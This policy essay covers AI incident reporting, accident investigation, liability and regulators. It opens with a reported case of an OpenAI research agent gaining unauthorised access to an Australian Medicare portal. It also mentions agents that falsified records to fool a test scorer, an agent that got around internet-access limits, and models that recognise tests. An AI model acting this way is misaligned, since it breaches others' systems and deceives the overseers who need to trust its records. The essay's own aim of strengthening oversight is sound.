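OpenAI discovered an earlier incident while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face break-in. The company had asked an internal agent to research medical spending in Australia. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

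Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from government emails and text messages. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, about eight weeks after it occurred. OpenAI first told the Australian government four weeks later, on 10 September, when it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its public inbox for security tips.

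Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the security flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident only nine days after the email arrived. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, had met Sam Altman in September, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

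On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. He said OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even when it did not fully understand an incident. It had told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours.

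Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and it was spending over $500,000 a day searching its records for more. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that this review went back to November 2025.

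OpenAI deserves some credit for looking, because it could probably have kept this incident secret. But victims should not have to rely on a developer to investigate itself. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches in Australia. The inquiry could not check this because it had no access to the transcripts.

In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. It plans to make companies report breaches and to create a regulator that can impose significant penalties, with legislation due in 2027. The government published the recommendations but withheld the full review, apparently for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The police did not investigate, because nobody had formally reported a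 crime. Parliament made many of the facts public by questioning Kwon and obtaining almost 100 pages of correspondence, which a minister released at a senator's request.

### What developers must report

In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. California, New York and the European Union have enacted reporting duties, but these mostly cover severe harm.

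| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act, for models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duty since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Companies that provide the models |
| What they report | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some deception of the developer | Similar incidents, after amendments brought the Act close to SB 53 | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights duties |
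| Who receives the report | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The new DIGIT office | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
| Internal use | Covered | Covered | Probably covered for released models; unclear for models never released |
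| Testing | Covered, except deception in a test designed to provoke it | Similar to California | The Act generally excludes testing before a model reaches the market |

Neither of OpenAI's incidents clearly fits the American definitions. Nobody was hurt, and a catastrophic risk under SB 53 involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face agents might have met California's deception test, because some of them falsified records. But the test also requires that the deception undermine the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to fool a test scorer. The Medicare breach would be even harder to fit into the definition.

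The EU's code of practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. This rule might cover an attack on another company, but OpenAI never put its research model on the market, so the AI Act may not apply to most of the agents involved. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would also require incident reports, but it excludes structured testing, so its coverage is similarly uncertain.

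Deadlines are also limited because they usually start only when the developer knows about the incident. If New York's 72-hour limit had applied to the Medicare breach, starting on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by 15 August. This would have shortened the 12-week delay by less than four weeks. The first eight weeks passed before OpenAI discovered the breach, and only better monitoring could have shortened them.

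A better definition would cover any case where a model enters someone else's system without permission or gets around limits on its own access, whether or not it causes harm. Both incidents would qualify. The authority would receive many more reports, so developers could send a few lines at first and a full account only when asked. Developers should also notify the victim. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not require this, although data breach laws sometimes do.

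California's emergency office must review the reports it receives, but SB 53 does not give it the investigative powers of an accident board, so a report may not lead to an investigation. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office will publish only an anonymised annual summary. Keeping some details secret helps stop attackers from exploiting unfixed security flaws, but other developers may need technical details to avoid repeating a mistake, and a summary published months later may not provide them.

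### Whistleblowers as a second channel

When managers ignore a warning or decide not to report it, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities. SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority or people inside the company with the power to act on it. A developer must not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

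Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. They must give the reporting employee monthly updates on any investigation and inform directors and officers of reports at least once a quarter. These updates make it harder for a manager to receive a complaint and then do nothing. But if an incident unfolds over a few days, a quarterly briefing will come too late for directors to intervene.

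The law also protects a disclosure only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that it poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Someone who saw agents reaching the internet in May might have struggled to show either. An OpenAI employee who knew about the Medicare breach in August would have had a further problem, because SB 53 does not list foreign governments among the authorities to which staff may report. These provisions generally do not cover contractors.

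New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law protects workers, including former employees and many contractors, who disclose a substantial and specific danger to public safety. The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the AI Office runs a confidential reporting channel.

Legislators could improve SB 53's whistleblower protections by extending them to anyone who works on a model, including contractors, and to reports of unauthorised access even if no catastrophe seems likely. Stronger protection would probably not have exposed the Medicare breach in June, though, because whistleblowers can only report what someone inside the company has noticed, and OpenAI says it did not learn of the breach until August.

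### How aviation investigates accidents

In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes and enforces the safety rules. Congress made the board independent of the Department of Transportation in a 1974 law. Investigators sometimes find that weak rules or poor supervision contributed to a crash, and a regulator that investigated itself would have a reason to overlook those failures.

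The US National Transportation Safety Board can demand documents and testimony, enter the site of an accident and take custody of the wreckage and flight recorders. Manufacturers and airlines supply experts because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes the final report. It publishes recommendations but cannot fine anyone or order an airline to change its procedures. When a recommendation concerns the Federal Aviation Administration, the Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal.

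International rules for investigating aviation accidents make prevention the only purpose and exclude assigning blame. American law supports this separation by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's reports from use in lawsuits for damages. Injured people can still seek compensation using factual evidence that the board's investigators collected.

Aviation also learns from events that nearly became accidents. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United warned its own pilots, but the TWA crew did not receive the warning.

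The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, lets pilots, controllers and mechanics report mistakes confidentially. NASA runs it, so reports go to an organisation that cannot punish the people who file them. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns.

The FAA will generally not use these reports for enforcement. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the penalty if the mistake was inadvertent and the person reported it within ten days and meets certain other conditions. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots therefore have a reason to report honest errors, but cannot escape a penalty for deliberate misconduct by reporting it.

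### An investigation body for AI

Shortly after the Hugging Face break-in, METR called for regular investigations of misbehaving agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a process in which companies would log all such incidents and examine the most serious in depth. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct these investigations or at least review them. Investigators would try to establish why the agents misbehaved and how their training had contributed. OpenAI excluded the role of training from the scope of the August investigation.

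A commenter on the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* argued that legislators should consider forcing companies to give investigators the kind of access the NTSB has once an incident reaches a set severity. For AI, this would mean the right to preserve transcripts, run the model, interview staff and decide which questions to ask. Developers could provide technical help and identify information that would be dangerous to publish, but they could not remove other findings.

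The United States has already tried a board with limited powers to investigate major cybersecurity incidents. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022, could not compel companies to provide evidence, and some of its members worked for technology companies. It still published a severe report on Microsoft's security in 2024, with the company's cooperation. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. A statute could better protect an AI board by establishing it in law and giving its members fixed terms, and could also let it demand evidence.

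Aviation's methods would not all transfer easily. Crash investigators can often recover wreckage, whereas the evidence about AI agents may exist only on the developer's computers, and the agents may have altered it. A developer should therefore have to preserve its records as soon as it suspects an incident, ideally in storage that agents cannot reach. One developer alone notified over 100 organisations, so the board would also have to be selective. It could study a few cases thoroughly and use short reports to look for patterns in the rest.

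The investigation board should choose cases partly by the harm they could have caused. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, called the direct consequences of the Medicare breach minor, but a similar agent might enter a hospital's systems. If the board investigated only after deaths, it would miss warnings like the one the United crew gave before the TWA crash.

Penalties can discourage this kind of reporting. Suppose a developer discovers an incident that would bring a $10 million penalty, and outsiders have a 20% chance of finding it. If concealment adds $1 million to the penalty, SB 53's maximum for failing to report, the expected cost of staying silent is $2.2 million, while reporting costs $10 million. The additional penalty for concealment would have to exceed $40 million to make reporting cheaper. If the authority halved the original penalty for companies that reported promptly,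 the additional penalty would only have to exceed $15 million.

According to HeadTopics, Australia expects to give some protection from penalties to companies that report in time. It is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. Such an offence could make developers more careful, but could also lead them to consult lawyers before telling investigators anything. The law would need to make clear that a prompt, honest report of a near miss will not itself lead to prosecution, while concealment and reckless conduct still can.

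Protecting individual employees is easier to justify than protecting their employer. The aviation system mainly reassures pilots and mechanics who might lose their licences over a mistake, and an engineer who let a test continue on 27 June would have similar worries. A large AI company can afford penalties and lawyers, and has already benefited from the work that led to the incident. Investigators could therefore promise engineers that their statements would not be used to punish them, while the regulator could still penalise the company on other evidence.

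An investigator that cannot punish also needs a regulator able to act on its findings. No US agency currently regulates frontier AI as the FAA regulates aviation, so a new board would have to address many of its recommendations to the companies, which could refuse them or adopt changes that did not work. OpenAI announced its corrections in August, but in September an agent in training again got around limits on its internet access, and the company then paused further work. A regulator could have required OpenAI to show that the August corrections worked before resuming training.

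## Who answers for harm that appears years later

Investigators examined the Hugging Face break-in within weeks, while OpenAI still had the transcripts and its researchers could still answer questions. Some harm from AI will take much longer to appear. A model might write control software for a dam with a flaw that causes a failure 15 years later, or help design an implant that slowly poisons patients.

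### Five things that have to last

Holding anyone to account years later requires a defendant that still exists, records of what happened, a legal claim that has not expired, a way to prove the cause, and money to pay damages.

The defendant may disappear because AI companies merge, fail or sell their models. Another company may also have retrained the model since its release. If the developer published the weights, thousands of people may have made their own versions, and nobody may know who made the harmful one.

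A court would need to know which version of the model was running, what instructions it received and what it produced, but such records tend to disappear before the companies do. OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after a user deletes it. A court order in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit stopped these erasures for several months in 2025, over OpenAI's objection that keeping the conversations harmed users' privacy. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for ten years, but logs for as little as six months. Even the ten-year retention period for auditors in California's AB 1405 would end before the dam failed.

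Logs alone would not be enough to establish who was responsible for harm that appears years later. Gao (2026), in *AI And Institutional Alzheimers*, describes an investment committee that has stored every prompt and output but cannot say who made a decision, on what authority or over whose objections. Gao recommends keeping what a later reviewer would need, including the evidence, assumptions, dissent and rejected alternatives. For a frontier model, that would mean keeping a copy of the weights, the test results, and a record of who approved the release and who argued against it.

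A legal claim can expire before anyone is hurt. Some time limits start when victims learn of their injury, but others start when the company sells the product. Legislators set these limits because memories fade and companies need to know when they can no longer be sued.

Proving the cause is difficult when several companies contributed to the harm, or when nobody can tell whose product was involved. From the 1940s to 1971, American doctors prescribed the drug DES to pregnant women, and some of their daughters later developed cancer. Many companies had made the drug, and the daughters often could not show which one had supplied their mothers. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's share of the market. This approach worked because the companies sold the same drug, and courts would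 find it harder to apply to AI models, which differ from one another.

Even victims who win may not be paid in full. The asbestos producer Johns-Manville filed for bankruptcy in 1982, and since 1995 the trust that took over its liabilities has paid 10% or less of the assessed value of each claim.

### What a distant liability weighs today

These uncertainties reduce a company's reason to be careful now. Suppose that a developer's model will cause a $1 billion liability in 15 years. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the liability is equivalent to $315 million today, because that sum would grow to $1 billion by then. If there is a 50% chance that the company will still exist, and a 60% chance that proof will survive, the liability weighs only about $95 million in its decisions:

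$1 billion ÷ 1.08¹⁵ × 0.5 × 0.6 ≈ $95 million

The company would therefore refuse to spend $150 million today on a precaution that would certainly prevent the harm.

| Illustrative case | Chance that someone can pay | Chance that proof survives | Weight today |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reform | 50% | 60% | $95 million |
| Compulsory record retention | 50% | 90% | $142 million |
| Guaranteed funds, at the company's expense | 100% | 60% | $189 million |
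| Both | 100% | 90% | $284 million |

Better records would not quite give the company enough reason to buy the precaution, but guaranteed funds would, provided the company pays for the guarantee at a price that reflects its own risk. If taxpayers provided the guarantee for free, victims would be better protected, but the company would still count the liability as only $95 million when making that decision. The two reforms also support each other, because a company's failure can destroy its records, while a copy held by a regulator or an independent archive would survive.

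Neither reform changes the discount rate. At 3%, which a government might use for long-term decisions, the liability would have a present value of $642 million. The calculation also assumes that the victims can still sue. If their claims expired ten years after the model's release, every figure in the table would fall to zero.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), has a ten-year limit of this kind, but it removes several other obstacles. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Models released earlier remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. A substantial modification would probably bring an older model under the new rules, because the EU treats the modified version as a new product.

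The new directive covers software, including AI systems, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. Victims must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but they do not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Companies cannot limit their liability to victims by contract, and member states cannot cap it.

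A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product lacks a logging function that the law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim has to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely contributed to the damage. According to the directive's recitals, a victim does not have to explain the inner workings of an AI system to qualify for this lower standard. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

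These rules help only if evidence exists. A company has to disclose what is at its disposal, but the directive sets no retention period, so a developer that has lawfully deleted its logs may have little to disclose. Germany has gone further by letting courts also order third parties, such as suppliers and market surveillance authorities, to disclose evidence, as A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains. Victims could then obtain surviving records even if the developer no longer exists.

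Victims have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Their right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to emerge. A patient slowly poisoned by an implant could therefore sue in year 15, but someone injured when the dam failed that year could not. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, so a model that its developer often retrains may stay within the limit, while one that a customer runs unchanged for 15 years will not.

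A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, since tests miss many flaws. But the relevant period includes all the time the manufacturer controls the product, for instance because it can still update it. A developer that kept offering a model after researchers learned how to find the flaw could not rely on earlier ignorance. Member states may remove the defence in some circumstances, and Finland does not allow it.

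The directive protects only individuals, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it against OpenAI. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of non-professional data. It does not cover privacy violations or purely financial losses.

The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplied outside commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for it, and anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it back on the market becomes its manufacturer. A victim can therefore often sue the business that used an open-weight model, though that business may have far less money than the original developer. Courts may have to decide whether a large company that gives away weights to attract paying customers is acting commercially.

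Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many seem likely to be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had drafts, seven had taken only initial steps and five had made no known progress. Germany published its law on 27 October, so at least four states have now finished. Ireland had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). If a state misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. The state's courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and victims may have a claim against the state.

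The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by someone's fault. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover testing and development, which would address incidents like the Hugging Face break-in. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act is already a full rulebook. But the AI Act's fines go to public authorities rather than to victims. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission defended the withdrawal.

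Britain may follow the EU in treating software as a product. The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that the Law Commission is consulting until January 2027 on making this change for software and AI systems.

### Strict liability and Weil's punitive damages

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that US law should treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do such things are strictly liable, so they pay for the harm they cause even if they took reasonable care. This would help victims in old cases because they would not have to reconstruct what a careful developer would have done 15 years earlier. They would still have to prove that the model caused the harm.

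A catastrophe could cost far more than the developer and its insurers could pay, and strict liability does not solve this "judgment-proof" problem. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes punitive damages in cases where compensation is possible, so that developers face the expected liability for a catastrophe before one happens.

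A simplified calculation shows the reasoning. If P is the chance of a catastrophe, H is the harm it would cause and q is the chance of a smaller incident that leads to a lawsuit, punitive damages in that lawsuit should be:

D = (P × H) ÷ q

Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, an expected harm of $100 million. If it also has a 10% chance of causing a smaller incident, a court should award $1 billion in punitive damages when that incident occurs. The developer then expects to pay $100 million, which equals the expected harm from the catastrophe. The payment also comes sooner. At an 8% discount rate, $1 billion due in two years is worth $857 million today, compared with $315 million if it is due in 15 years.

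A developer could reduce these payments by preventing small incidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. A filter that halved the chance of a small incident, for example, would save the developer $50 million in expected damages. Weil acknowledges this problem in a comment on his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He wants the formula to depend heavily on how closely the harm in the lawsuit is linked to the uninsurable risk. An agent that escaped from a test and damaged another company's servers might then lead to a large award, while a chatbot's bad tax advice would not.

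The main weakness is that a court would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000, the award would rise from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the evidence might not show which figure was better. American law is another obstacle, because punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness. Legislators could change that requirement, but the Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would be constitutional. If compensation were $10 million, a punitive award of $1 billion would be 100 times that amount.

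### Insurance

Large awards have little effect if the developer cannot pay them. A notice of a talk by Weil (Harvard College, 2026) describes a framework that adds compulsory insurance, with requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer may outlast the developer, and its premiums make the developer pay for some of the risk now. The insurer can also charge less to companies that take better precautions.

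Many insurers, however, are moving to exclude AI from their cover. Verisk, which writes standard insurance wording, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes a lawyer who has seen insurers increasingly ask state regulators for permission to use them. Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* explains that some insurers refuse all cover where AI is involved. These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which ordinary businesses buy, so a clinic that uses an AI model could be uninsured.

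Insurers may be excluding AI because they prefer to sell separate policies at a higher price, so the exclusions do not prove that AI is uninsurable. But if a government made insurance compulsory before insurers offered enough of it, it would in effect ban the activity. To avoid this, the government might have to provide some of the cover itself.

The type of insurance policy also matters for delayed harm. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims that victims make while it is in force, so a policy from the year of release would not cover a claim made 15 years later. An "occurrence" policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the claim comes decades afterwards. American insurers have paid many asbestos claims under old policies of this type. But if a flaw first causes harm in year 15, an occurrence policy must cover that year. Developers would therefore need to buy cover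 in advance for the years after they withdraw a model or close.

Victims also need a way to claim from the insurer. Italy's Decree 160/2026, in force since 30 September, lets people harmed by an AI system sue the liability insurer directly, according to Mondaq's *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*. This could help them when the insured company has disappeared.

### Shared and advance funds

In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets out who pays for nuclear accidents too large for one insurer. Operators of large reactors must buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more, every operator contributes up to about $166 million per reactor, in annual instalments, regardless of who caused it. Together, the insurance and these contributions provide about $16 billion. Operators are not liable beyond that amount, and Congress decides whether to provide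 more.

The shared layer would still be available if the operator responsible failed. It also gives every operator a reason to care about the others' safety. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators created an institute that inspects plants and compares their performance. In a similar shared layer for AI, six developers could pledge $5 billion each, or $30 billion in total. But if an accident led governments to switch off every frontier model, all six would lose revenue just when they had to pay. So they might have to deposit part of the money or obtain bank guarantees beforehand.

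The cap is the most controversial part of Price-Anderson. Japan's government estimates the cost of the Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, well over $100 billion, so the American scheme could leave victims or taxpayers with most of the cost of a similar accident. Supporters of the cap reply that private companies would not have built reactors without it.

American reactor operators must also secure funding for decommissioning before a plant closes, usually by paying into a trust they do not control. Decommissioning is certain to happen and engineers can estimate its cost, whereas most harms from an AI model are uncertain and hard to price. If every developer set aside the full cost of every possible disaster, most of the money would sit unused, so insurance and shared funds are better suited to unlikely harms.

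Advance funds would work well for predictable costs, such as storing a model's weights and records after its developer closes. If secure storage cost $2 million a year, a fund earning 3% would need about $35 million to preserve this evidence for 25 years, the longest period allowed by the EU's directive. That is a small expense for a frontier developer. But if storage used up the fund, nothing would be left to compensate victims. The directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people whose defendants are insolvent or no longer exist.

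### Successor companies and named executives

When two companies merge, the resulting company normally takes on the liabilities of both. A company that buys only another's assets usually does not take on the seller's liabilities, unless it agrees to or is in substance the same business as the seller. A buyer could therefore acquire a developer's models and hire its staff, leaving future victims to sue a company with no assets.

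General Motors began fitting faulty ignition switches in its cars in the early 2000s. It went bankrupt in 2009, and a new company bought most of its assets under a court order that shielded the buyer from many older claims. The new company recalled the cars in 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked the switches to 124 deaths. In 2016 an appeals court let some lawsuits proceed because the old company had not told car owners about the defect before the bankruptcy sale. If the old company had given proper notice, the victims might have lost these claims, even though many could not yet have known they would be hurt.

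AI companies also make deals that are harder to classify. In August 2024 Google licensed technology from the chatbot company Character.AI and hired its founders without buying the company. A mother who blamed a Character.AI chatbot for her son's death sued both companies, and in May 2025 a federal judge allowed claims against Google to proceed. The parties later agreed to settle, so the court never decided how much responsibility Google had.

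A statute could make anyone who acquires a frontier model's weights, including under a licence, responsible for the model's records and future claims. Nuclear law offers a precedent, because an operator needs the regulator's consent to transfer a reactor licence, and the regulator checks whether the buyer can pay for decommissioning. The statute would lower the price of AI companies with risky models, which would give their owners a reason to make the models safer before selling. It could also discourage a careful company from rescuing a failing one, so the regulator might need the power to limit the rescuer's responsibility.

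A chief executive who expects to leave in five years may care little about a liability in 15, even if the company will still exist. Making executives personally responsible addresses this problem. Since 2016, every senior manager at a British bank has needed a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks the rules in a manager's area, regulators can fine or ban the manager if they failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a computer migration that went wrong five years earlier. From 2015, British rules also required banks to be able to reclaim senior staff's bonuses for at least seven years.

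An AI developer could name the executive responsible for each release and hold back part of that person's pay for ten years. The quarterly certifications in Jayapal's charter framework would also record who vouched for a system's safety. Personal liability cannot cover the damages from a large disaster. A company might also choose a junior executive to take the blame, so the law should assign responsibility to the person with the power to stop the release. At OpenAI, that person is the chief executive or a designee.

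Italy's Decree 160/2026 makes it a criminal offence to omit mandatory safeguards or human oversight from a high-risk AI system when this endangers life or safety. But the EU has postponed its main requirements for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so prosecutors may have few cases before then.

### The case against heavy liability

Developers do not receive all the benefits of their models, so making them pay for all the harm could lead them to withhold useful products. American vaccine makers faced this problem in the 1980s, when lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine drove most of its manufacturers out of the market. In 1986 Congress created a programme that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A tax on each dose pays for it, so the money does not depend on any one manufacturer's survival. A similar fund could cover common injuries from AI, but the tax would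 have to be higher for models with worse records, because a flat tax would give developers no extra reason to be careful.

Heavy liability also favours large companies, which can afford insurance and lawyers. A university that published a model might face claims it could not pay. Weil's proposal to link insurance requirements to dangerous capabilities would spare most small developers, but not those whose models have such capabilities. Including them seems right, because a catastrophe does as much harm when a small company causes it.

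Another objection is that liability encourages secrecy, because a developer that expects lawsuits may delete old logs as soon as the law allows. The EU's presumption of defectiveness partly counters this, but it applies when a company fails to disclose evidence it has, not when it lawfully deleted that evidence years earlier. Legislators who extend liability should therefore extend retention duties to match. They would also have to protect users' privacy, for example by requiring developers to keep records of tests and release decisions for 25 years but ordinary conversations for much less time.

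Legal scholars also disagree about how large a role liability can play in AI governance. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argue that liability should mostly fill gaps until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people.

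Weil's argument is strongest for harms that courts can trace and insurers can cover. For a catastrophe, it depends on punitive awards that American courts may not allow and on probabilities that nobody can yet estimate well. Even with a well-funded liability system, therefore, someone would still need the power to stop a dangerous release.

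## Keeping the overseers competent, independent and accountable

An agency that can stop a dangerous release today may lack the staff or the independence to do so in ten years. One way it can lose its independence is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often shape regulation for their own benefit. A company may gain or lose billions of dollars from a rule, while each member of the public has little at stake, so companies put more effort into influencing the agency.

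### How an oversight body weakens

Officials can be captured without being bribed, because those who learn about AI mainly from the developers' engineers may come to see the risks as those engineers do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, notes that oversight relies on the overseer being able to evaluate what it oversees. He rates six ways of governing AI. Disclosing a secret formula that predicts reoffending would solve much of the problem, because any statistician could then assess it. But frontier models can recognise tests and change their behaviour, so even full access to their weights and training logs may not be enough to evaluate them. The ratings are one person's judgement, and Rost acknowledges that frontier oversight may score badly simply because much of it is voluntary.

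Officials may also go easy on a company because they hope to work there. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But Ed deHaan and three colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers for securities regulators who later left to defend companies had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because being tough showed potential employers their skill.

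A two-year ban on joining a regulated company would reduce the temptation but make recruitment harder. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US government's AI testing center, plans to pay new AI research scientists about $144,000 to $169,000 a year, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. If an AI company would pay the same person $600,000 a year, they would forgo about $1.3 million by spending three years in government. The agency could keep paying former staff their salaries during the ban, which would cost up to $340,000 each.

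Even an honest and expert agency can fall behind. Stanford Law School's *AI and the Accountability Lag* suggests asking how much an institution's capacity to investigate and correct decisions grows as AI activity grows. Suppose an agency's caseload doubles every year while its staff grows by 20%. After five years it has 32 times the work and 2.5 times the staff, so each case gets about 8% of the staff time it once did. A person may still sign every decision, but with little time to review it. At the health insurer Cigna, company doctors reportedly denied claims in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

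### Three government testing bodies

The European Union, Britain and the United States each have a public body that examines frontier models. The American one began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that its main role had barely changed. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump told agencies in September to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

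| | EU AI Office | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 125 in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff | A share of the 93 posts for all of NIST's AI work |
| Funding | About €46.5 million to set it up | About £66 million a year | About $11 million a year, with $27 million requested for 2027 |
| Power over developers | Can demand documents and evaluate models, with fines for refusal | None; developers cooperate voluntarily | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |

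These official figures are only roughly comparable. The AI Office's staff include people who promote AI research and adoption, so fewer than 125 enforce the rules for frontier models. The American figure excludes a temporary loan from a government technology fund. The think tank IFP includes the loan and puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million. On that basis, the British institute has almost six times as much money as its American counterpart and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

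The 2027 budget request would pay for 34 new posts. NIST expects to publish eight evaluations of frontier models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. IFP estimates that the center would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it. Jay Obernolte, whose bill would give it $20 million, thinks it needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. At the end of September, NIST (2026) listed the center's frontier assessment team as not hiring.

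Politics has also weakened the center. In April the White House removed the center's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which the administration distrusted. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, though the center's website lists one of a Chinese model released that month.

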